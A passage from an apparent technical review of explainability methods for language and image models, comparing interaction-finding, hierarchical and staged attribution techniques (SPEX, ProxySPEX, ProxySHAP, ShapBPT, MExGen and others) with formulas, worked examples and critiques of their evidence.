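| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
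| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX did better than single-feature scores in every group. Its advantage over the older interaction methods is its ability to handle long texts, not greater accuracy on short ones. KernelSHAP had a negative $R^2$ on most long texts, as low as −17 on the longest reviews, but this is a poor test of KernelSHAP because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the whole text, not to predict outputs for half of it.

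On Sentiment, SPEX's lead over single-word scores shrinks from 0.25 for reviews of 32 to 63 words to 0.12 for the longest reviews. In the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. Long reviews probably contain many weak effects that are each too small to decode.

On HotpotQA, SPEX also recovered more of the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer than older methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was exactly the three marked sentences. But the annotations don't show which sentences interact, so this only partly tests whether SPEX finds interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for interpretation methods and includes SPEX among its examples of language-model methods that struggle to meet some of them. Yu also co-wrote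 *SPEX*.

### Trees that find the same interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" interact as a group of three, some of the pairs and single words probably matter as well.

To test this, they listed the groups with the $k$ largest coefficients. For each group, they then calculated what share of the subgroups formed by removing one member were also on the list. Suppose the list consists of the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list and {3} isn't. The other three score 1, so the average is 7/8. On 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was consistently above 80%.

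This evidence is weaker than it seems. A single word's only such subgroup is the empty group, which has a large coefficient whenever the average output is far from zero. Single words then score 1 automatically, so a list that was four-fifths single words would score at least 80% regardless of its larger groups. A separate score for pairs and larger groups would be more convincing. The test also used small models, DistilBERT and CLIP, the latter of which matches images with captions.

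ProxySPEX uses decision trees to exploit the hierarchy. It masks random subsets of the words, records the model's outputs and fits trees that predict the output from the words present. Training builds each tree greedily, choosing at each step the split that reduces the prediction error most. In the two-word example, the tree splits on "never" first, because outputs average 0.55 with the word and 0.35 without it. It then splits both branches on "fails" and reproduces the table exactly. If neither word had an average effect, no first split would reduce the error, and a greedy search could easily miss the pair.

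ProxySPEX uses gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. A short calculation turns each tree into Fourier coefficients, starting at the leaves. In the branch without "never", the output is 0.60 if "fails" is absent and 0.10 if it is present. Half the sum gives the branch's average, 0.35, and half the difference gives its coefficient for "fails", 0.25. In the branch with "never", the average is 0.55 and the coefficient is −0.35. Combining the two averages in the same way gives 0.45 for the overall average and −0.10 for "never". Combining the two "fails" coefficients gives −0.05 for "fails" and 0.30 for the interaction between the two words. These are the same four coefficients as before. The program then keeps only the largest coefficients, and Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to match the full set.

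The ProxySPEX paper compared its method with LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one score and sets many of the scores to zero. The texts had 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences, and the image–caption pairs had 60 to 85 features. ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. ProxySPEX also matched SPEX's $R^2$ on the sentiment and captioning tasks with about a tenth as many model calls.

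The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For a larger model it should be closer to tenfold, since calls to the model would take most of the time. The saving may also depend on the length of the text. Butler and colleagues set their budgets at 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$ calls, which for 1,000 features means about 20,000 to 80,000. SPEX's standard budget of 43,008 falls inside that range. The rule is a heuristic, so a long text may need fewer calls, but they didn't test any text with more than 512 words.

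The same procedure works for anything a program can switch off. In one case study, the features were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and each "call" meant training a new classifier on half of them. This was feasible only because other researchers had already published results from 300,000 such training runs. For 60 test images, ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicates whose effects overlapped, and pairs that affected the prediction more together than separately. Butler and colleagues judged these pairs by looking at them and did not measure a success rate.

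In another case study, the features were the 96 attention heads (parallel units that compute attention) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Measuring the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of heads switched off took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. On the remaining 111 questions, models pruned according to ProxySPEX did better than models pruned according to LASSO or the best of 5,000 random prunings. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones. With so few questions, the standard error of an accuracy is between four and five percentage points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

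### Interaction scores straight from the tree

ProxySPEX discards small coefficients, so a score that depends on many of them can be wrong. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which measures how much individual contributors of training data affect an image generator, makes this criticism and computes Shapley values directly on the trees. ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), does the same for interactions.

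The score of a pair measures how much more the two features change the output together than separately, averaged over which other features are present. With only two words, there are no other features to average over, so the score is 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.20. Adding the separate effects of −0.40 and −0.50 to 0.60 would give −0.30, but the actual output is 0.90, which is 1.20 higher.

ProxySHAP gets such scores from the leaves of a tree. A mask ends up at leaf $j$ if it keeps all the features in a set $R_j$ and none of those in a set $L_j$. If the leaf predicts $c_j$, the score of a group $S$ is

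$$\phi_S = \sum_{j:\; S \subseteq L_j \cup R_j} c_j\; \lambda\big(|L_j|,\, |R_j|,\, |S \cap L_j|,\, |S|\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a known weight that depends only on the four counts. In the two-word tree it is +1 for the leaves with both words or neither, and −1 for the other two, which gives 1.20 again. The calculation is exact for the tree, and the time per group grows only in proportion to the tree's size. A tree of depth $d$ can have up to $4^d$ Fourier coefficients, so ProxySPEX's extraction becomes slow for deep trees. ProxySHAP's was usually between twice and more than 10,000 times as fast. This matters less for large language models, because model calls take most of the time there.

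Exact scores for the trees can still be wrong for the model. Interaction scores are additive, so

$$\phi_S(v) = \phi_S(\hat v) + \phi_S(v - \hat v).$$

ProxySHAP can estimate the last term, the correction for the trees' errors, by taking a weighted average of those errors over the masks it has already used. For single features this reliably helps. For groups of $k \geq 2$ features, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of such an average is at most of the order of

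$$\frac{r^2\, n^{k-1}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of calls and $r$ is the largest error to be averaged. They also show that the variance can actually grow this fast. Take 10,000 calls and ignore the constant factor. For pairs among 14 words, the typical error of the correction is then about 4% of $r$. For pairs among 1,000 words it is about 32% of $r$, and for groups of three it is ten times $r$, so the correction would do more harm than good. The proof assumes separate masks for fitting the trees and correcting them, but reusing the same masks worked better in practice. As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$.

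Tests on 54 datasets measured ProxySHAP's error against exact interaction scores where these were available. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. One exception was pairwise interactions in datasets with about 30 features, where the older KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had a lower error if it had enough calls.

These results are only weak evidence about long texts, however. Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tables, and the only text dataset has 14 features. All three datasets with more than 1,000 features are tables, and the model explained there is made of boosted trees, which other boosted trees should be good at imitating. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model, but those had far fewer features. The largest real examples were image–caption pairs with 60 to 72 features, where ProxySHAP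 without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX for the same computing time.

### When many interactions matter

SPEX's decoding fails when a model's output depends on hundreds of coefficients of similar size, because most of its 256 sums then contain several large ones, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. This can happen even without complicated interactions. A classifier that added up 1,000 small word effects would have 1,000 coefficients of similar size, too many for SPEX at its usual settings, although an ordinary regression could estimate them.

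ProxySPEX also has trouble when interactions are few but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five features, with no effects from smaller groups, and its boosted trees did poorly. Such a function is sparse, so it should suit SPEX better.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, provides some independent evidence that sparsity is common. It finds that only a small fraction of interactions are relatively strong and that the vast majority are close to zero. But a long text has so many possible groups that very weak interactions could still add up to a substantial effect. The $R^2$ values are more informative, and they lie between 0.48 and 0.67 for the question-answering tasks with more than 30 features. Users can detect a poor fit by checking the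 surrogate's predictions on a few hundred new masks, though a low score doesn't show which interactions are missing.

Even a good surrogate can be hard to read, because two hundred coefficients, though far fewer than $2^{1000}$, still make a long list of overlapping groups of words. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both name this as a limitation and call for better visualisation.

### Evidence from larger models

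The models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so it is an open question whether interactions are equally sparse in much larger models. For HotpotQA and DROP, *ProxySPEX* lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models in its main text but the 3-billion-parameter one in its appendix.

The one exception is a case study on GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Kang and colleagues gave it a trolley problem of about 50 words with the dilemma removed. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

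KernelSHAP attributed the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model had recognised the familiar puzzle and given its usual answer. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later reports a test in which replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

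This is good evidence that "trolley" alone was not responsible. It doesn't establish an interaction among all four words, because Butler and colleagues don't report the result of replacing only "pulling" and "lever". If that had worked equally well, "trolley" would not have contributed to the error.

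## Explaining images from large regions down to small ones

Explaining an image takes fewer model calls if the method scores large regions first and then divides only the ones that matter. ShapBPT, a method from 2026, explains an image this way with 100 to 1,000 calls. The result depends on whether the regions match what the model uses, but ShapBPT draws them mainly by colour, before it runs the model.

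### Building up from words and patches

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced hierarchical explanations of single predictions. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), merges features into larger and larger groups and scores each group. In the paper's toy example, "very" strengthens "good", so "very good" gets a high positive score, and adding "not" makes the whole phrase negative. A reader can see which merge changed the sign.

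To score a group, ACD splits every value inside the network into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. A layer's weights multiply the two parts separately, and its constants are shared out in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU neuron the rule is

$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta).$$

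If the group contributes 3 and the rest −2, the neuron outputs 1, and ACD records 3 for the group and −2 for the rest. The group's score is its part of the final output. Computing one score takes about as long as a forward pass and works without masked inputs, but it requires the network's weights and a rule for every type of layer. Singh and colleagues supplied rules for convolutional and recurrent networks, but not for the attention layers of transformers.

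ACD starts merging from the highest-scoring single features. It then tries adding a neighbouring word or patch to each group and prioritises the additions that raise the score most. In a photograph that an image classifier labelled "puck", ACD found one important patch on the puck and another on the hockey player's skates. The network could separate "puck" from the other leading classes only when the two patches merged, which suggests the network had learned that skates go with pucks.

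To test whether such explanations help people, Singh and colleagues showed eleven graduate students explanations from two networks, one of them damaged by shuffling some of its weights, and asked which network was more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, the students beat guessing with only one of the four methods, ACD, but its lead over the others was not significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15). On film reviews, they beat guessing both with ACD and with the same scores shown without a hierarchy, and the difference between the two was not significant.

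The students also ranked the methods by how much trust they inspired. ACD came first on both photographs and film reviews, by a significant margin each time, and averaged 3.5 out of 4 on photographs. But every prediction in this part was correct, so ACD might inspire just as much trust in a wrong prediction.

### Sharing credit among groups, then within them

ShapBPT works from the whole image down to smaller regions and needs only the model's outputs. Its scores are Owen values, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for cooperative games whose players belong to groups. Owen's method first divides the total among the groups by Shapley's rule, treating each group as a single player, and then divides each group's share among its members. In this second step, every other group is either entirely present or entirely absent.

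If each region splits in two, and each half may split again, the regions form a binary tree. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive a recursion for this case. Let $T$ be the region being divided, $T_1$ the half that contains pixel $i$, $T_2$ the other half, and $Q$ the part of the image outside $T$ that is visible. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits}\\[4pt] \dfrac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

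The first line averages over the cases where the other half is visible and where it is hidden. The second line takes the change in output when the whole region appears and divides it equally among the region's $|T|$ pixels. The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $T$ equal to the whole image.

Take a photograph of a dog with four regions: head, body, grass and sky. The tree first separates the dog from the background, then splits each in two. Let the classifier return these (invented) probabilities of "dog":

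| Regions visible | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| head | 0.60 |
| body | 0.20 |
| grass | 0.10 |
| head, body | 0.80 |
| head, grass | 0.70 |
| body, grass | 0.40 |
| head, body, grass | 0.90 |

The sky never changes the output, so each row holds with or without it. Adding the head raises the output by 0.50 when no other region is present, by 0.60 when only the body is, by 0.60 when only the whole background is, and by 0.50 when all the other regions are. The recursion averages these four changes, so the head's Owen value is 0.55. The body gets 0.20, the grass 0.05 and the sky 0. The values add up to 0.80, the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty image.

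The ordinary Shapley values are 0.53, 0.18, 0.08 and 0. The grass's Owen value is two fifths lower than its Shapley value because the grass helps most when only the body is visible, and the recursion never measures the effect of adding the grass to just part of the dog. A different tree would give different scores, unless the model is linear.

The documentation of SHAP, the software package that made Owen values a common way to explain images, describes this restriction as an advantage. If the tree groups correlated features together, the group's total doesn't depend on how the model behaves when only some of them are masked. For example, the dog's total of 0.75 comes only from images in which the dog is complete or missing. This avoids some of the unnatural inputs that random masking creates, although replacing the whole dog with grey also produces an unnatural image.

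### From exponential to quadratic

Splitting a region takes two model calls, one with each half visible. It also creates four smaller problems, since each half must be divided with the other half visible and with it hidden. The number of calls for a balanced tree of depth $d$ is therefore $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$, with $a(0) = 0$, which gives

$$a(d) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(4^d - 1),$$

plus two calls for the empty and the full image. The dog example has depth 2 and needs 12 calls instead of 16. A tree of depth $d$ has $n = 2^d$ regions at the bottom, so $4^d$ is simply $n^2$:

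| Regions | Calls with a balanced tree | All subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 32 | 684 | 4.3 billion |
| 196 (patches) | about 26,000 | about $10^{59}$ |
| 50,176 (pixels of a 224 × 224 image) | about 1.7 billion | about $10^{15{,}104}$ |

At 1,000 calls a second, the patches would take 26 seconds and the pixels 19 days. A budget of 1,000 calls is enough to complete the tree only to depth 5, which has 32 regions.

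The remedy is to distribute the calls unevenly. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the program repeatedly splits the region with the largest total score, using two calls per split, until it reaches the call limit. The pixels in each final region share its score equally. A large patch of irrelevant sky can then remain in one piece while the program divides the dog's head more finely.

Under this rule, however, a region whose helpful and harmful parts cancel has a score near zero, so the program may never split it. The paper's pseudocode is also inconsistent with the rule, because it orders the splits only by a weight that halves at each level, which would fill the tree level by level regardless of the model's output.

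### Cutting by halves or by colour

SHAP's Partition Explainer, the standard tool of this kind, cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side. The first cut splits an object in the centre of the picture. Following the object's outline takes many small rectangles, and these require a lot of computation because each level of the tree doubles the number of contexts in which the explainer must test a region.

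ShapBPT uses a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers developed around 2000 for encoding images. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

$$\text{dist} = c^2 \cdot a \cdot \sqrt{p},$$

where $a$ and $p$ are the area and perimeter of the merged region. The term $c^2$ adds up the squared colour ranges, that is, the squared difference between the highest and lowest value in each of the three colour channels. A 224 × 224 image takes 50,175 merges, none of which needs a model call.

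Merging two patches of sky might give a range of 5 in each channel, so $c^2$ is 75. A merge of the same size and shape across the edge of a dark roof might give a range of 100 in each channel, so $c^2$ is 30,000 and the distance is 400 times as large. Merges across strong edges therefore tend to come last, near the top of the tree. Since the explanation starts at the top, its first cuts tend to follow strong edges. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced.

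LIME's super-pixels follow edges too, but they are fixed in advance, so a bad segmentation can't be repaired. ShapBPT uses the model's outputs to choose which branches to refine. Modern segmentation software such as Segment Anything is better at finding objects, but its masks overlap and don't form a tree, so the Owen recursion can't use them directly.

### Results at 100, 500 and 1,000 calls

Rashid and colleagues ran seven comparisons. Three used ImageNet classifiers (ResNet50 and two vision transformers), and the others used an object detector, a facial-attribute model, a hazelnut defect detector and an artificial model. They scored each method with insertion and deletion tests and by how well its top-ranked pixels overlapped a labelled outline of the object or defect. Overlap is again intersection over union, taken either at the best cut-off or averaged over all cut-offs.

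Overall, ShapBPT did better than the Partition Explainer, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 calls. Its clearest win was on Swin, one of the vision transformers, where its three versions (100, 500 and 1,000 calls) took the top three of 13 places on every measure. On ResNet50, the Partition Explainer was slightly better at insertion and worse at deletion. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 calls on the artificial model, the Partition Explainer needed many more calls to match ShapBPT's scores.

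The paper reports statistically significant differences, but its test only checks whether all the methods have the same average, so it can't show that ShapBPT beats its nearest rival.

They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four photographs by how much each explanation helped them understand the prediction. One of the competing methods was GradCAM, which uses gradients to highlight areas in a late layer of the network and produces blurry maps.

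| Method | Ranked first | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT, 1,000 calls | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME, 1,000 calls | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition Explainer, 1,000 calls | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer is clear (p = 0.00008), but its leads over GradCAM and LIME are not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The students said they liked its crisp maps with little noise, which is a preference about presentation. Nobody tested whether the maps helped the students predict what the classifier would do.

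### A hierarchy taken from the model

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, also use Owen values but use the model to help build the tree, which need not be binary. In their example, 50 features form two groups, each with five subgroups of five features. They calculate that this takes $2^{2+5+5} = 4{,}096$ evaluations, compared with $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for exact Shapley values. That is right as an order of magnitude, but scoring all 50 features takes 9,724 different masks. With groups of two to ten, the number of evaluations grows roughly between the square and the cube of the number of features.

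Zhou and colleagues argue that in a good hierarchy, if the model assigns a small region to a class, it must also assign every larger region containing it to that class. For example, if the model classifies a dog's face on its own as "dog", it must do the same for any larger region that contains the face. A fixed grid can break this consistency condition by merging the face with distracting background.

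O-Shap first divides the image along detected edges. It then runs the model on one segment at a time, with the rest masked, and merges neighbouring segments whose outputs are similar. It therefore measures whether regions matter equally, instead of assuming that regions of similar colour do. However, a small segment on its own may contain nothing the model can recognise. If most segments produce the same low output, the comparison can't separate important segments from unimportant ones.

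The proof that O-Shap's trees meet the condition assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs, which rules out interactions between the parts. For example, a model might classify two striped patches as "zebra" separately but as "sofa" when they are merged.

For a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, O-Shap had the best average overlap with object outlines, at 0.34 compared with 0.28 for plain SHAP. But plain SHAP agreed better with bounding boxes (rectangles around the objects), scoring 0.61 compared with 0.47 for O-Shap. Zhou and colleagues list a test that perturbs the image among their measures, but don't report its results in their main comparison.

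O-Shap's running time depends little on the size of the model. An explanation took 2.36 seconds for ResNet18 and 2.55 for ResNet101, while plain SHAP's time doubled from 2.00 to 4.11 seconds. But when the image grew from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, O-Shap's time rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19 seconds, while SHAP's rose only from 1.64 to 4.19. Neither program can have computed exact scores for every pixel that quickly, so O-Shap presumably scored segments and SHAP presumably sampled masks.

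### When regions that look alike don't matter alike

ShapBPT relies on the idea that parts of an image with similar colour and a coherent shape probably have similar Shapley values. The most direct evidence is a test on 100 images, in which removing colour from the distance formula lowered the best overlap by 24%, while removing the perimeter lowered it by only 4%. But overlap measures agreement with object outlines, so the test shows that colour helps to find objects, not that it helps to find what the model uses.

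A classifier might recognise leopards by their spotted texture. The spots and the fur between them differ strongly in colour, so the tree tends to separate them. Some masks will then show spots without fur or fur without spots, and neither shows the texture. If the tree keeps the leopard in one piece instead, its total score may be right, but the map would look the same if the classifier relied on the animal's outline.

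Scattered pixels are even harder to identify. If ten decisive pixels lie in an unsplit region of 3,000 pixels with a score of 0.30, every pixel in the region gets 0.0001, so the map doesn't distinguish the ten from the rest. Isolating one pixel 16 levels down, with every combination of surrounding regions, takes about 131,000 calls. Even if the program spent a budget of 1,000 calls entirely on the path to that pixel, it could complete only eight levels, reaching a patch of about 200 pixels. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the specks in gradient maps reflect pixels that matter, and a ShapBPT map at these budgets can't settle the question because its smoothness comes from the method.

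Reliance on the background is easier to detect. A snowfield or a clear sky is a large region of uniform colour, so it can get its own score after a few cuts. ACD's detection of the skates also shows that a hierarchy can reveal evidence outside the labelled object. Background that matters mainly in combination with part of the object, like the grass in the dog example, is harder to detect because the recursion may never measure its effect in that combination.

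As with words that people have marked, a faithful explanation can overlap poorly with the area people labelled. If a model uses skates to recognise a puck, a map that correctly highlights the skates will match the puck's outline less well than one that leaves them out. Rashid and colleagues accept that a model may not use the labelled area, but argue that this doesn't bias the comparison because every method is tested under the same conditions. I doubt this, because ShapBPT's regions and the labelled outlines both follow visible edges, which may give ShapBPT an advantage.

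 Its maps can overlap well with an object even if the model pays little attention to the object's border.

The artificial model avoids this problem because its output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, which makes the outline the right answer by construction. ShapBPT beat the Partition Explainer at every budget here, although LIME with 500 or 1,000 calls ranked above ShapBPT on overlap at the best cut-off. But every pixel of the object matters equally to this model, so it satisfies ShapBPT's assumption perfectly and can't be used to test it.

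For both vision transformers and the face model, ShapBPT's overlap was best with 100 model calls and worst with 1,000, while its insertion and deletion scores were best with 1,000 and worst with 100. Extra calls bring its attributions closer to the Owen values of the full tree, so overlap should have improved too if it measured faithfulness. A plausible reason is that the first few cuts outline the whole object, and later ones pick out the parts the model relies on most.

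## Explaining answers from long documents in stages

Documents are already divided into paragraphs, sentences and words, so a method that explains them in stages can use these units instead of inferring regions from colour, as ShapBPT does. MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models) scores every sentence and then breaks up only the few with the highest scores. For a 40-sentence document, this takes about a sixth as many model calls as scoring every word. However, MExGen can miss a fact that the document states twice, because removing either statement alone changes the output little. Models that reason at length before answering pose another problem, because much of the text their answers depend on is text they generated.

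### Turning an answer into a number

Attribution needs a number that can rise or fall when features are masked. A classifier returns a probability, but a model that summarises a news article returns text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, convert the text with a function they call a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the scalarizer can be the average log-probability of the original output:

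$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x).$$

Here $x$ is the masked document, and $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the tokens the model generated from the complete document. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their average log-probability is −0.51. If removing a sentence lowers the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the average falls to −1.26, so the sentence's score is the difference, 0.75.

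Many commercial models return only text. The program then has the model write a new output for each masked document and measures how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures:

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | average log-probability of the original output (needs the model's probabilities) |
| Sim | similarity of the two outputs' embeddings |
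| BERTScore | how well the tokens of the two outputs match, given their context |
| BARTScore | how probable a separate model finds the original output after reading the new one |
| Log NLI | how confident an inference model is that the two outputs imply each other |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested SUMM, a close relative of BARTScore from the SHAP software. The choice of scalarizer affects the explanation. The rankings from BERTScore and SUMM had a correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering, and Log Prob's rankings differed more clearly from the rest. Explanations made with Log Prob also did well when evaluated with other scalarizers, so they recommend it where probabilities are available. Log Prob also takes less computation, because a single run of the model can score the whole original output, while the text-only measures require the model to generate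 a new output token by token.

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, apply a similar approach to programming requests. Their method, FeatureSHAP, groups the words of a request into meaningful parts, such as the task and each constraint, and scores each part by comparing the model's outputs with and without it. To test the method, they inserted irrelevant parts that left the output unchanged, and FeatureSHAP correctly gave these parts negligible scores.

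### Sentences first, then words

MExGen uses language-processing software to split a document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It then scores the units with one of three methods. For each method, the number of model calls is proportional to the number of units.

Leave-one-out masks one unit at a time and records how far the scalarizer's value falls. L-SHAP, a local version of Shapley values, also masks some of the unit's neighbours. The score of unit $s$ is

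$$\xi_s = \sum_{A} \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}},$$

where $x^{(A)}$ is the document with the units in $A$ masked, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of that size. In the experiments, $A$ contained at most two units, all within two positions of $s$. That gives 11 sets per unit, but neighbouring units share many of the masked texts, so $n$ units need only $9n - 21$ different ones.

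C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but uses only ten masked texts per unit. It masks at most three units at once, so the masked texts stay close to the original document, unlike the half-empty inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP often use.

After the first round, MExGen splits the top-scoring sentences into smaller units, leaves the other sentences whole, and scores everything again. In the summarization experiments, it splits up to three sentences into phrases. In the question-answering experiments, it splits only the top sentence, into words.

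A document with 40 sentences of 20 words each has 800 words, and a flat explanation scores each word. A staged explanation scores the 40 sentences first. If it then splits three of them into words, the second round scores 97 units, made up of the 37 other sentences and 60 words.

| Method | Flat | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 800 calls | 40 + 97 = 137 calls |
| L-SHAP | 7,179 calls | 339 + 852 = 1,191 calls |
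| C-LIME | 8,000 calls | 400 + 970 = 1,370 calls |

On a 70-billion-parameter model that takes a third of a second per call, a flat C-LIME explanation would take about 45 minutes and a staged one under 8 minutes. The saving is smaller if the final units are larger. If each sentence has four phrases, a flat explanation by phrase takes 1,600 calls with C-LIME and a staged one 890.

### How well MExGen does

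Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on DistilBart (306 million parameters), Flan-T5-Large (770 million) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion). DistilBart and Flan-UL2 summarised 100 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail datasets. Flan-T5-Large answered 200 questions from SQuAD, whose contexts are single paragraphs.

The main measure is a deletion test, which removes tokens and tracks how far the scalarizer's value falls. The score is the area under this perturbation curve until 20% of the tokens are gone, and higher is better. The main comparison was with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, which works with clusters of tokens. It could make as many calls as L-SHAP or C-LIME, whichever needed more.

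| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP every time, by a wide margin on DistilBart and a narrow one on the other two models. L-SHAP did better than C-LIME on one of the five pairs and tied with it on another, although the paper describes C-LIME as consistently the best method. Leave-one-out reached 86% to 98% of C-LIME's area with a tenth of the calls, so it may be the better choice when calls are limited.

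In the version published in 2025, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare MExGen's explanations with those that language models give of their own answers, and find MExGen's more faithful.

In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared explanations of DistilBart's summaries. Between 62% and 65% preferred explanations made with BERTScore, while about 30% preferred those made with Log Prob. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, but neither differed significantly from PartitionSHAP. They were judging plausibility, not faithfulness, and the automated tests had favoured Log Prob.

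The study gives little support for the second stage. A majority of 56% preferred explanations that also broke up the top sentences to explanations by sentence alone, but this majority was not significant. A reader who is satisfied with sentences can stop after the first round and avoid most of the calls.

### A fact stated twice

Suppose sentence 5 of a 40-sentence contract states that Illinois law applies, and sentence 31 repeats it. A model has to name the state whose law applies. Let it give the answer "Illinois" these (invented) probabilities:

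| Sentences left in | Probability of "Illinois" |
|---|---|
| both | 0.92 |
| only sentence 5 | 0.90 |
| only sentence 31 | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.05 |

When the scalarizer is the probability itself, leave-one-out gives each of the two sentences that state the answer a score of 0.02. A sentence that only names the parties could easily score 0.03, so the program may split that sentence and leave both answer sentences whole. L-SHAP does no better, because the two sentences are too far apart for it to mask them together. C-LIME can mask both, but only one in 260 sets of three sentences contains the pair. Even if all 400 of its masked texts lacked three sentences, only one or two would be expected to lack both.

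With the rest of the contract in place, each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.435. The value is high because the average also includes the case where the other sentence is missing. MExGen avoids such cases to save model calls and keep the masked texts natural. SPEX's interaction search could find the pair without grouping, but it takes tens of thousands of calls.

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) had earlier introduced HEDGE, a method that starts with the whole text and repeatedly divides it where the parts on either side interact least. HEDGE measures interaction with the same kind of pair score as ProxySHAP, but considers only the neighbouring parts as context. In the review "a waste of good performance", it keeps "waste of good" together long enough to show that the phrase is negative despite the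 word "good".

On SST, the dataset of film-review sentences, HEDGE had the best deletion scores for all three classifiers tested, though by small margins. With BERT, deleting the words HEDGE ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.479 on average, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out. But HEDGE doesn't suit long documents. It has to try every cut and run the model on each side, so the first cut of an 800-word text takes about 1,600 model calls. It also divides text only into continuous stretches, so it can't group sentences 5 and 31 without including everything in between.

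TreeFinder tackles redundancy by also testing what each part can do alone. Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues, in *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, score a part $r$ of a document $C$ by

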